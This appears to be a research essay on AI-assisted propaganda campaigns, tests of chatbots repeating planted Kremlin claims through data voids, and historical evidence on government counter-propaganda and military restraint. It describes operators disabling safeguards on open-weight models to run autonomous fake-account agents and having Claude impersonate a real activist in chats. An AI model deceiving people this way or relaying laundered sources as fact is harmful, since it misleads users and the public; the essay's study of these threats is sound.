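Investigators may mostly catch the clumsiest campaigns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 clumsy campaigns and 20 skilled ones are running, and investigators find half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. They would find 40 clumsy campaigns and 1 skilled one, so skilled campaigns would make up about 2% of the known cases but 20% of the total. Anyone judging from the known cases would then underestimate what AI can do for a propagandist.

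Selective publication may bias the record in the other direction, though nobody knows which bias is larger. Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel for its report, so the dullest failures are probably missing.

Low reach can also result from a ban. Anthropic often detects an operation while its operators are still building it, and it removed LKM's account before the network could gain a real audience. The figures for that operation are therefore weak evidence of the reach it would have had after another year. Anthropic also depends on public sources and other companies to find out what happens to material once it leaves Claude.

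Some campaigns need very few readers. Anthropic linked one operation to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence. Its operator used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council in the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. The operator also prepared files on members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates. The operation could succeed if a few dozen diplomats believed the testimony. Anthropic writes in its list of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but it writes in its case study that it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

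A campaign may also aim to change what people talk about instead of what they believe. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe how they measured this for Storm-1516, a Russian operation. They followed 11 invented stories about President Zelensky's supposed extravagance, including one in which his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could measure that story's share of the conversation by counting posts on X that contained both words. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of all posts about Zelensky in the week after it appeared.

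Linvill argues that this can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. The 8% probably includes people who mocked or corrected the stories, as did the 72,000 mentions of the student in the Bondi Junction case. The researchers also needed well-documented stories with distinctive words, and stories that failed immediately are less likely to be well documented. The 8% figure covers the whole campaign, including the influencers who spread the stories, so it does not isolate what AI added.

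Storm-1516 has reached large audiences elsewhere too. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online. NewsGuard counted 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, which drew 274 million views, or about 8 million per claim. But one person can account for several views, and a view does not show that anyone believed the claim.

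Operators' own figures are even less reliable. An Istanbul company that sold an election-manipulation service in Malaysia used Claude to build displays of the likes and views its fake accounts had generated. One showed millions for a senior official's account, a number Anthropic could not verify. An agency that pays for such a service may learn only how active its fake accounts are.

Laboratory results on persuasion do not show whether these campaigns changed minds, because the largest effects came from conversations and most of the campaigns produced posts, articles or broadcasts. In Anthropic's report, the closest match to those conversations is the work of the People's Mojahedin Organization, which is an exiled Iranian opposition movement rather than a state. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who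 apparently did not know that an AI was involved. Nobody measured whether those contacts changed their minds.

### American models that report on their users, and Chinese models that do not

Attackers who accept no ethical limits still often choose constrained systems, even though the models may refuse some requests and their developers can see the work and ban the user. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, a request the operator made to draw the security forces against them. The refusals may have protected those individuals, but neither ended the wider campaign.

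Using a monitored model can expose much more of a campaign than the content the AI wrote. OpenAI's Burke Institute investigation began with AI-written social media posts and led to a website, a "sovereignty index" and a set of Telegram channels, although ChatGPT had not written the website's articles. The operators saved some effort on promotional posts, but their use of ChatGPT exposed the institution they were promoting.

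OpenAI found it ironic that Chinese operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and could not tell why they had used an American model. The operators may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient. OpenAI had reported in February that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, where American companies could not monitor their use.

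In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report that Iran, China and groups in Israel combined Chinese open-weight models with AI agents. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with false posts, with very little human involvement. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards, so the systems were fully unconstrained. The campaigns show that AI can now run every stage of an influence operation, but Frenkel and colleagues call them crude, so they do not show that AI can do this well.

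There is less evidence that Russian campaigns use Chinese models. Vlahčević Lisinski writes that OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 found Russian-linked actors using DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a case study from the same month, describes a Russian operation that tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. Access is no obstacle. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek processed 21.2% and 13.5% of the text on Yandex's business platform in the first half of the year. Those figures cover ordinary commercial customers and do not show how many of them are propagandists.

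China's own use is better documented because internal papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy leaked. The papers suggested that GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links the company's public AI platform to DeepSeek-R1. No American AI company could have found this work by reviewing its own customers' requests. The published record therefore probably overstates how much attackers depend on constrained models, because the developers of those models are the ones who publish reports.

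### Planting claims where chatbots will find them

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If a propagandist publishes a claim that no reliable outlet has covered, the search may return only the propagandist's pages. Researchers call this gap in reliable coverage a data void. A website with few visitors can then reach people who ask a chatbot about the subject, which is another reason not to dismiss a campaign for having few readers. LKM designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, although Anthropic did not test whether any chatbot used them.

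Some operators have set out to exploit this route. RBC-Ukraine, citing a Bloomberg investigation, describes a leaked Russian plan for a network of Wikipedia-style websites, with monthly updates, to feed six AI platforms. Bloomberg confirmed that 42 of the sites existed, and European officials and researchers believed the documents were authentic. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

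A chatbot can also pick up propaganda that was not aimed at AI systems. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, known as "LLM grooming", from cases in which a false story has spread so widely that it appears in ordinary search results. A chatbot's error is therefore not proof that a deliberate attempt to corrupt it succeeded.

Estimates of how often chatbots pass on Russian propaganda vary with the questions and with what counts as a failure:

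- Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time.
- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, looked at sources instead of claims. Russian state-attributed content appeared in 18% of responses to 300 queries. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and almost a quarter for questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

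A newer test, reported in Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), produced a much higher headline figure. It was about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

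"Repeated" includes answers that went on to question or contradict the claim. Multiplying out the published percentages gives a more useful breakdown:

| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

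By this measure, Claude presented about one claim in five as true, and Mistral about one in three. The models had nearly identical headline scores but differed greatly in how well they warned the reader.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state media said it had, but the Global Disinformation Index said it had not. Mistral answered that Russia had taken the village, citing the Russian Ministry of Defence without caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation.

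The test is weak evidence of chatbots' everyday reliability, because the researchers deliberately chose subjects with few good sources. They tested only two models and combined false claims with merely contested ones. The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as settled fact. If the 128 answers include many such repeats, they cover far fewer than 128 separate claims.

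Blocking known propaganda sites did not clearly help. The researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 matched answers. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only 1 with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 versus 13), and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. One possible explanation is that other websites had already copied the claims.

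A model's own knowledge gives it some protection against propaganda when it does not search. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests, in English, Estonian and Russian, whether models push back on propaganda without outside help. Claude models took six of the top ten places, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The two tests used different models and questions, so comparing them does not prove that web access caused the failures. But training does not cover recent events, such as whether a village changed hands last week, so a model has to rely on what it finds when it searches.

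### How an honest model spreads a lie

The fake video about James Talarico shows how little time an attacker may need. Independent researchers, including the analysis company Graphika, traced the video to Storm-1516, and X suspended the account that had posted it. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the false accusation. Brandt notes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. A user who saw the citations without opening them would have thought the claim was better supported than it was.

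Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting the chatbots or merely benefited from them. It is also unknown how many people saw the false answers or whether those answers affected anyone's vote.

A model can follow a truth constraint and still spread a lie if it relies on a bad source. In the Talarico case, the testers asked whether he had faced such an accusation. Answering only "yes" would have been accurate, because the video did accuse him, but would have misled anyone who did not know the video was fake.

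Attackers can make a bad source look more reliable by repeating its claims in other outlets. A chatbot that treats several Russian outlets carrying the same story as independent makes the same mistake as a reader who counts fifty accounts run by one operator as fifty people. The chatbot has to work out where a claim began and tell the user when all the sources for it lead back to one interested party. Claude did this for Volnoye, but a rule that only forbids false statements does not require it.

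## The record of government counter-propaganda

Governments traced false stories to their sources long before chatbots existed. Some published their findings under their own names, and others responded with fake radio stations or covert personas. Hardly anyone measured what audiences believed before and after these efforts, so most of the evidence is indirect, such as what a hostile government did next or how many people followed an account.

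### The Soviet story about AIDS

In 1983 the Patriot, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, claimed that the US military had created the AIDS virus as a weapon. As Schoen and Lamb (2012) recount in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, the story circulated for about two years in minor publications, most of them KGB-controlled or sympathetic to Moscow. An official Soviet weekly printed it in 1985. In 1987 alone it appeared more than 40 times in the Soviet-controlled press, and outlets in over 80 countries repeated it in 30 languages.

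"Active measures" was the Soviet term for influence operations, including forgeries and planted stories. The United States answered them through the Active Measures Working Group, an interagency committee with no budget and fewer than 20 members, who served part time. The Wilson Center sums up the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". The group took on only cases it could expose convincingly with unclassified or declassified evidence.

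Its 1987 report set out the factual and scientific errors in the AIDS story but attracted little attention at first. About three months later, Mikhail Gorbachev held up a heavily marked copy in a meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz and complained that it nourished hatred of the Soviet Union. Shultz, who had not read the report, refused to apologise. Three days later, the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story. In 1988 the two governments agreed to hold regular meetings about disinformation and set up a fax link for complaints.

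Other pressures besides the report also pushed Moscow to drop the AIDS story. The United States was refusing to cooperate on AIDS research while Moscow kept repeating the story, and Gorbachev wanted progress on arms control. Schoen and Lamb accept that he might have changed course without the working group, but argue that the group hastened his decision. The KGB continued to use some disinformation. A former member of the working group was still responding to a version of the AIDS story in the 1990s, so the Soviet retraction evidently did not end the rumour.

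Schoen and Lamb acknowledge that there are no systematic studies of foreign opinion before and after the group's work. Their evidence about journalists is better. An Austrian publication that received a forged document checked it with the US embassy in Vienna, and the Austrian press then reported the forgery as Soviet disinformation. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung examined the American accusations and found them justified. These are a few favourable anecdotes, but they suggest exposure can work by teaching editors to check, even when it doesn't reach the public directly.

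Other claims about the group's success are weaker. It detected 4 Soviet forgeries from 1980, 7 from 1981, 9 from 1982 and 12 from 1983, but the Soviets may have been forging more, or the Americans may have become better at finding forgeries. Schoen and Lamb also give the group some credit for "quintupling the Soviet disinformation budget". Estimates put that budget at $3–4 billion a year in the early 1980s, and some insiders believed it was three to five times as large by the end of the decade. Nothing ties the increase to the group, and if Moscow spent more because its campaigns were succeeding, the increase would be evidence against the group.

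The American government's own deceptions made the group's work harder. When the Washington Post reported that the Reagan administration had set up the group, it opened by mentioning reports that the administration had misused the press to deceive the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. This implied that all governments use such deception. Herbert Romerstein, the group's most influential expert, denied that the United States used political forgeries against the Soviet Union, but American intelligence had forged the letters from the East German trade ministry. The Wilson Center describes disinformation as a core tactic of both superpowers.

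### Warnings before an invasion and replies within hours

A government can also expose a lie before anyone tells it. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments repeatedly released intelligence about its plans. In January, Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. On 3 February, American officials said Russia had planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war.

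The US officials who warned that Russia would invade Ukraine withheld most of their evidence to protect their sources, and many people remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Even President Zelensky played down the danger in January 2022. The invasion then publicly confirmed the officials' central prediction, which seldom happens with a government's claims about an opponent's intentions.

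The warnings did not prevent the war, but they may have helped to unite other countries against it. On 2 March, 141 states backed a UN resolution condemning the invasion and 35 abstained, down from 58 abstentions after the seizure of Crimea. But columns of tanks are much harder to deny than unmarked soldiers, so the drop in abstentions is weak evidence that the warnings worked. It is also impossible to tell whether publicity made Russia abandon the film.

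Taiwan's ministries concentrate on speed, trying to answer false stories within hours, in few words and with pictures that people will want to share. In February 2020, a rumour that mask factories would use up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, posted a cartoon of himself from behind, with the message that everyone has only one pair of buttocks and an explanation that masks and toilet paper use different materials. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that the panic ended within a day or two.

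Taiwan's example is one of the few that concern how people behaved. But the account comes from the government that published the cartoon, and panic buying often stops by itself once people have stocked up. Nobody compared towns where the cartoon was seen with towns where it wasn't.

### British stations that pretended to be German

During the Second World War, the BBC broadcast openly to Germany while a secret department, the Political Warfare Executive, operated stations that posed as German. The journalist Sefton Delmer ran the best known. One of his stations, which began in May 1941, featured "Der Chef", supposedly a patriotic Prussian officer, who cursed Churchill and told lurid invented stories about corrupt Nazi officials. Stafford Cripps, a member of the War Cabinet, protested about its obscenity in 1942.

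From 1943, Delmer's later station, Soldatensender Calais, posed as a broadcaster for German troops. It broadcast popular music, sport and largely accurate news, with misleading items mixed in. A powerful transmitter helped it reach a large audience. Delmer wanted his staff to check their facts and lie only on purpose, because soldiers who caught the station in a careless mistake would stop believing the rest.

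Many captured soldiers told British interrogators that they had listened to the station. This is better evidence of reach than most covert programmes have, but prisoners are not a random sample of an army and have reasons to please their captors. It also does not show that listening made anyone surrender, since German morale was falling because Germany was losing the war. The British did not run the same station without its lies for comparison, so the music, the news and the transmitter may explain most of whatever success it had.

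Delmer's success therefore does not show that a rule against false statements would have done Britain much harm, though a rule against hidden identity would have ended the station. The station also operated in conditions that modern governments seldom have. Its listeners had few other sources of news, the war was a fight for national survival, and the broadcasts ended when the war did.

### The campaign against China's vaccine

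The Pentagon's secret campaign in the Philippines began in the spring of 2020. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) identified at least 300 fake accounts on Twitter, now X, almost all created that summer. Many of their posts used a slogan meaning "China is the virus". Some called Chinese masks and vaccines fake. Other accounts, aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, stoked fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin, although the manufacturer Sinovac has said its vaccine contains no pork products.

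The officers behind the vaccine campaign were responding to real propaganda. Chinese officials had suggested without evidence that an American service member brought the virus to Wuhan, and Beijing was winning influence by promising vaccines to poorer countries. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. One said afterwards that "we're stooping lower than the Chinese". The Pentagon could overrule them because a secret 2019 order had let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia. The Biden White House banned the campaign in spring 2021, and it ended by midyear.

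Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether they put anyone off vaccination. The fake accounts, of which there were at least 300, had tens of thousands of followers between them, or fewer than about 330 each on average. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million. But Filipinos had been wary of vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and many already distrusted China.

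So the campaign may have caused deaths, had almost no effect, or done something in between. There is no sign that it gained the United States much influence. A senior officer told Reuters that Washington had shared vaccines poorly, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". An honest campaign would also have had few American vaccines to advertise.

### Fake accounts with almost no audience

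In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed a set of accounts that promoted American interests in Central Asia, the Middle East, Iran and Afghanistan. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analysed the covert campaigns, which spanned nearly five years. The operators used computer-generated faces and sham news outlets, as hostile states do. Both platforms traced the activity to the United States, and Twitter also traced it to Britain, but neither named an agency.

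The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and some of the Facebook pages had probably acquired fake ones. In Central Asia, 10 Facebook posts drew more than 1,000 reactions. But two videos went viral with hundreds of thousands of views each, one about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

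The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This suggests that an account can disclose such a connection and still find an audience. Whether disclosure helps attract one is unclear, because Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not match the open and covert accounts for age, subject or spending.

The operators were also careless. Several groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and some did so at intervals of 15 or 30 minutes. Facebook told the Pentagon in 2020 that its staff had easily identified the military's fake accounts. An AI agent could vary its timing and wording, so the failure of these accounts is only weak evidence about what a competent covert campaign could achieve today.

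### Buying readers with mostly accurate news

After *Unheard Voice* appeared, the Pentagon reviewed its secret online operations. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026), by a co-author of *Unheard Voice*, describes what seems to have followed. It links seven news sites to a Pentagon contractor that was advertising all of them. The sites do not appear to use fake personas to spread their articles. The newer disclosures mention US government funding but not the military, and social media profiles for at least two of the sites carried no disclosure.

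The sites' main accounts drew more than 67 million views on X. The Spanish-language account of one site, Entorno Diario, received over 56 million of them with 227 posts, or about 247,000 views per post. Its English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. The Spanish site was aimed at Latin America, where fewer people would want the English version, which may explain some of the gap. But the views also rose and collapsed in a pattern that suggests they came from paid promotion.

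DiResta checked 42 of Entorno Diario's articles with the help of two language models and found only one major factual error. The site's propaganda relied on paltering, which means misleading readers through the choice and arrangement of true statements. About 70% of the articles mentioned China, and none appeared to portray its role in Latin America favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a local hospital, because the ambulance had to take her to one further away.

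Some readers were suspicious, and 24 people on X asked Grok, the platform's AI model, to check Entorno Diario's claims. Grok assessed the individual claims, but none of the replies DiResta reviewed mentioned that the US government funded the outlet. Only one user across the whole network seems to have worked that out. Nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' opinions of China.

### What the cases have in common

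The programmes broke different rules, which makes the truthful and deceptive ones hard to compare.

| Programme | False statements | Misleading use of facts | Hidden identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Measures Working Group | Apparently not | Apparently not | No |
| Intelligence releases in 2022 | Apparently not | Apparently not | No, though most evidence stayed secret |
| Taiwan's quick replies | Apparently not | Apparently not | No |
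| Soldatensender Calais | Yes, among accurate news | Yes | Yes |
| Philippine vaccine campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts removed in 2022 | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Entorno Diario and related sites | Rarely | Often | Partly |

No government in the table lied openly in its own name, and every programme that fully hid its identity also spread some falsehoods, so these cases don't show the effect of lying separately from the effect of hiding the speaker. The closest comparison is between the newer Pentagon sites and the fake accounts. The sites reached far more people while apparently making few false claims, but advertising explains their larger reach better than honesty does.

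The known cases are also a biased sample. The most successful covert campaigns may still be secret, as with those of hostile states. Governments advertise their truthful successes and have little reason to mention corrections that nobody read. Even Schoen and Lamb's careful study relies heavily on interviews with participants in the working group, and the group chose cases it expected to win.

People who see restraint as a handicap can interpret the Soviet case as a defeat for the truth. The AIDS story had four years to spread before Moscow withdrew it, and the working group could rebut only the lies it could disprove with publishable evidence. Accurate warnings in 2022 did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Those who hold this view can also argue that the Pentagon's fake accounts failed because they were badly made, since Soldatensender Calais shows that a skilled deceiver can hold an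 enemy's attention.

Murrow's successors, who think propaganda has to be truthful to work, stress the drawbacks in the same cases. A part-time committee whose public reports cost a few thousand dollars helped get a retraction from the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's covert accounts reached almost nobody and embarrassed the US government when they were exposed. Even Delmer needed accurate news to make his lies believable.

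The working group's success depended on an opponent who wanted better relations, and a government at war with its neighbour may not care about being caught. But the best example for those who want democracies to deceive is a radio station from 1943, and the modern campaigns with published figures had small audiences. The record gives little reason to expect large gains from letting a government's AI lie. It is weaker evidence about covert personas run by a capable AI, because no democracy is known to have tried that on a large scale and measured the result.

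### Offices that closed and offices that remain

The State Department's Global Engagement Center led American work against foreign disinformation for several years. It closed in December 2024 after Congress did not extend its mandate, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. The department created a lower-profile successor, the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025, saying it had censored Americans and cost more than $50 million a year.

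Representative Brian Mast called the centre "an un-American assault on free speech" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program*, 2025). Democrats argued that closing it would leave Russian and Chinese propaganda unopposed. The dispute revived in August 2026, when Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, released documents that she said proved the centre had taken part in censorship around the 2020 election. *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) disputes this, though DiResta's former employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, has faced similar accusations.

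The administration also cut funding for Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe. *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026) points out that these broadcasters work at arm's length from the government, which may make foreign audiences more willing to listen to them than to diplomats. Uren had worked with the Global Engagement Center and thought well of it.

In March 2026, Rubio told US embassies to counter anti-American propaganda. Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*, reports that a cable recommended X's Community Notes and unspecified AI tools, and told diplomats to coordinate with the military's psychological operations units. The cable also told embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. If those people do not say who recruited them, the programme will hide who is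 behind its messages, much as the Pentagon's earlier programmes did.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, supports this arrangement, arguing that embassies can monitor what is circulating locally and draw on their relationships with residents. It also notes that psychological operations units have supported embassies for decades. Uren doubts that busy diplomats can counter well-funded campaigns that have been running for years. Community Notes corrects individual posts instead of exposing the campaign behind them, and hostile accounts can block a note by faking disagreement. In October 2025 the State Department was reportedly considering reviving some of its old offices.

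Europe has kept more of its counter-propaganda capacity. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes how EU and NATO countries began tracking and exposing Russian disinformation after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The EU blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO's centre in Riga analyses threats. France set up the agency Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference, and Sweden established a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022.

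These European bodies mostly detect, expose and educate, none of which requires lying. Blocking a broadcaster is more forceful, and raises objections about free expression rather than honesty. CGSR's workshop found no agreed way to measure what American countermeasures achieve, so it is hard to say whether losing its offices made the United States much less effective.

### Ethical rules or political choices

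The American offices closed for reasons other than their rules against lying. The Active Measures Working Group declined in the late 1980s because experienced members left, relations with Moscow improved, and officials who had supported it departed after the Iran-Contra scandal. One well-placed source told Schoen and Lamb that Shultz, annoyed by the argument with Gorbachev, had ordered his department not to produce another such report. By the end, the government's specialist office had two people, and abolishing it saved almost no money.

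The Global Engagement Center is a less clear case, because its opponents gave an ethical reason for closing it. They argued that a government should not influence what its own citizens may say. If their account of the center is right, the United States lost some capacity to counter propaganda because of a principle. But that principle limits a government's power over speech at home, and a government could follow it strictly while using AI to lie to people abroad.

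Rules against deception stopped some operations. The White House ended the vaccine campaign, and the 2022 review seems to have moved the Pentagon away from fake personas. The published figures suggest that neither decision lost the government much of an audience. The older requirement for embassy approval was probably a greater burden, since former Pentagon officials said it often prevented commanders from answering Chinese messages quickly. It might also have stopped the vaccine campaign before it began. Nobody can count the useful operations such rules prevented, because they never took place.

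## What military restraint shows

Armed forces have long had to fight under rules that their opponents often ignore, and governments now worry about the same problem in propaganda. In warning about unethical AI weapons, Groen assumed that the side with rules is worse off. Political scientists have tested a version of that assumption with records from individual villages and districts. Their studies cover violence against civilians, not lying, but they test whether a population punishes the side that mistreats it.

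### Civilian deaths in Vietnam and Iraq

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, examined more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. American officers living in each district regularly answered questionnaires about the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The answers placed each hamlet on a five-point scale from full government control to full insurgent control. Pilots' reports gave the location of each air strike, and the researchers counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike landed within two kilometres.

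Aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so a simple comparison would make bombing look counterproductive even if it did nothing. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same level of control in July. Of the hamlets that insurgents fully controlled in July, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of the rest. They then matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar population, wealth, terrain and nearby insurgent strength, and estimated that bombing raised the chance of a hamlet staying under full insurgent control by 13 percentage points.

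They explain the result by how bombing changes a villager's choices. If the army kills only people who help the insurgents, staying out of the insurgency is the safe option. But bombs kill whoever lives in the area, so staying out gives no protection, and joining the insurgents may even be safer.

Kocher and colleagues had no measure of ground fighting, which could have affected both the bombing and who controlled a hamlet later. The economists Dell and Querubin found a cleaner comparison. The military targeted air strikes using an algorithm that rounded its scores, so places with nearly identical scores could fall on different sides of a threshold. Bombing again strengthened the insurgency and also weakened local government. Dell and Querubin then compared neighbouring military regions with different strategies. Overwhelming firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes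 towards the United States than a strategy that put more effort into winning people over.

Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), followed all 104 districts of Iraq week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They combined records of civilian deaths with military reports of 168,730 insurgent attacks. Because aggressive units might both kill more civilians and attract more attacks, the researchers accounted for each district's recent violence, then treated whether a stray bullet hit someone as largely a matter of luck.

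Insurgents attacked more often in the week after the US-led Coalition killed civilians, and less often after they killed civilians themselves while attacking troops. Condra and Shapiro think residents punished whichever side was responsible by changing how much they told the Coalition about where insurgents were. The pattern appeared in shootings and roadside bombings, which a tip-off can prevent, but not in rocket attacks from a distance.

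The size of the Coalition's penalty is much less certain than its direction. One method linked each civilian death to 0.0027 more attacks per 100,000 residents, and another to 0.16, about 60 times as many. By the larger estimate, a typical incident, which killed two civilians, led to about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district. The insurgents' penalty was statistically clear with only one method, and with neither in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

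The research on Vietnam and Iraq estimates how much an army harmed itself by killing civilians, including when its own rules permitted the attack. American rules in Vietnam, for example, restricted air strikes on populated places but did not prohibit them, and the required approval from a Vietnamese official was easy to get. The research did not compare soldiers who obeyed their rules with soldiers who broke them, but it suggests that stricter rules could have helped, provided the extra caution did not harm the army more in other ways.

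### Shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found the opposite in Chechnya. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian soldiers at two bases carried out 159 recorded artillery strikes on or near populated places, killing at least 265 people. At one base, soldiers deliberately fired at random times to make movement dangerous for insurgents. At the other, most strikes resulted from drunkenness or accidents. If the shells fell more or less at random, the shelled villages should be similar to the rest.

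Lyall compared 73 shelled villages with 74 others, matching them on features such as population, poverty and earlier fighting. Over the 90 days after a strike, insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier strikes did not provoke more attacks. Lyall suggests that residents may have blamed the insurgents for drawing Russian fire and pressed them to stop.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Outcome | Result |
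|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | Bombed and unbombed hamlets in Vietnam | Who controlled the hamlet three months later | Bombing helped the insurgents |
| Condra and Shapiro | Weeks with more and fewer civilian deaths in Iraqi districts | Insurgent attacks in the next week | Killing civilians hurt the side responsible |
| Lyall | Shelled and unshelled villages in Chechnya | Insurgent attacks over 90 days | Shelling reduced attacks |

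The studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Kocher and colleagues point out that a village may have few attacks because either the government or the insurgents control it completely, so a drop in attacks does not prove that the government is winning. But Condra and Shapiro also counted attacks and still found that killing civilians backfired, so the choice of outcome cannot explain the whole disagreement.

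The insurgents differed too. Small local groups did much of the fighting in Chechnya, and their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support, so villagers had less influence over them. The amount of violence may matter as well. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes research by Zhukov on Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, checked against data from 71 other countries. The research suggests that limited repression provokes rebels, while overwhelming repression can leave them unable to respond.

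Other scholars have questioned how much the Chechen result shows. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the Russian fire may not have been random. If gunners chose their targets for a reason, the shelled villages may have differed from the others in ways Lyall did not measure. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) distinguishes random violence from reprisals and argues that a short-term drop in attacks in one place does not prove that either works. Insurgents could, for example, wait a few months or fight elsewhere.

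Overall, the evidence favors the view that harming civilians backfires, especially since two different research designs produced the same finding for Vietnam. But it does not support a general rule that brutality fails.

### Rules that depend on the opponent

Civilians can punish a side for breaking the rules, and so can its opponent, by retaliating. The political scientist James Morrow studied such retaliation in wars between states from 1899 to 1991. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, he split each war into pairs of opponents, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each state followed the rules in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners.

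Morrow (2007) found in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that reciprocity was stronger when both opponents had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies were more likely to follow a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Morrow (2014) explains that a treaty creates a shared expectation of restraint, and that the threat of a response in kind enforces that restraint when self-control fails.

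The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that armies still depend on reciprocity in practice, even where the legal texts say one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. It interprets reciprocity broadly, to include the hope that a soldier who treats prisoners well will be seen as lawful and civilised.

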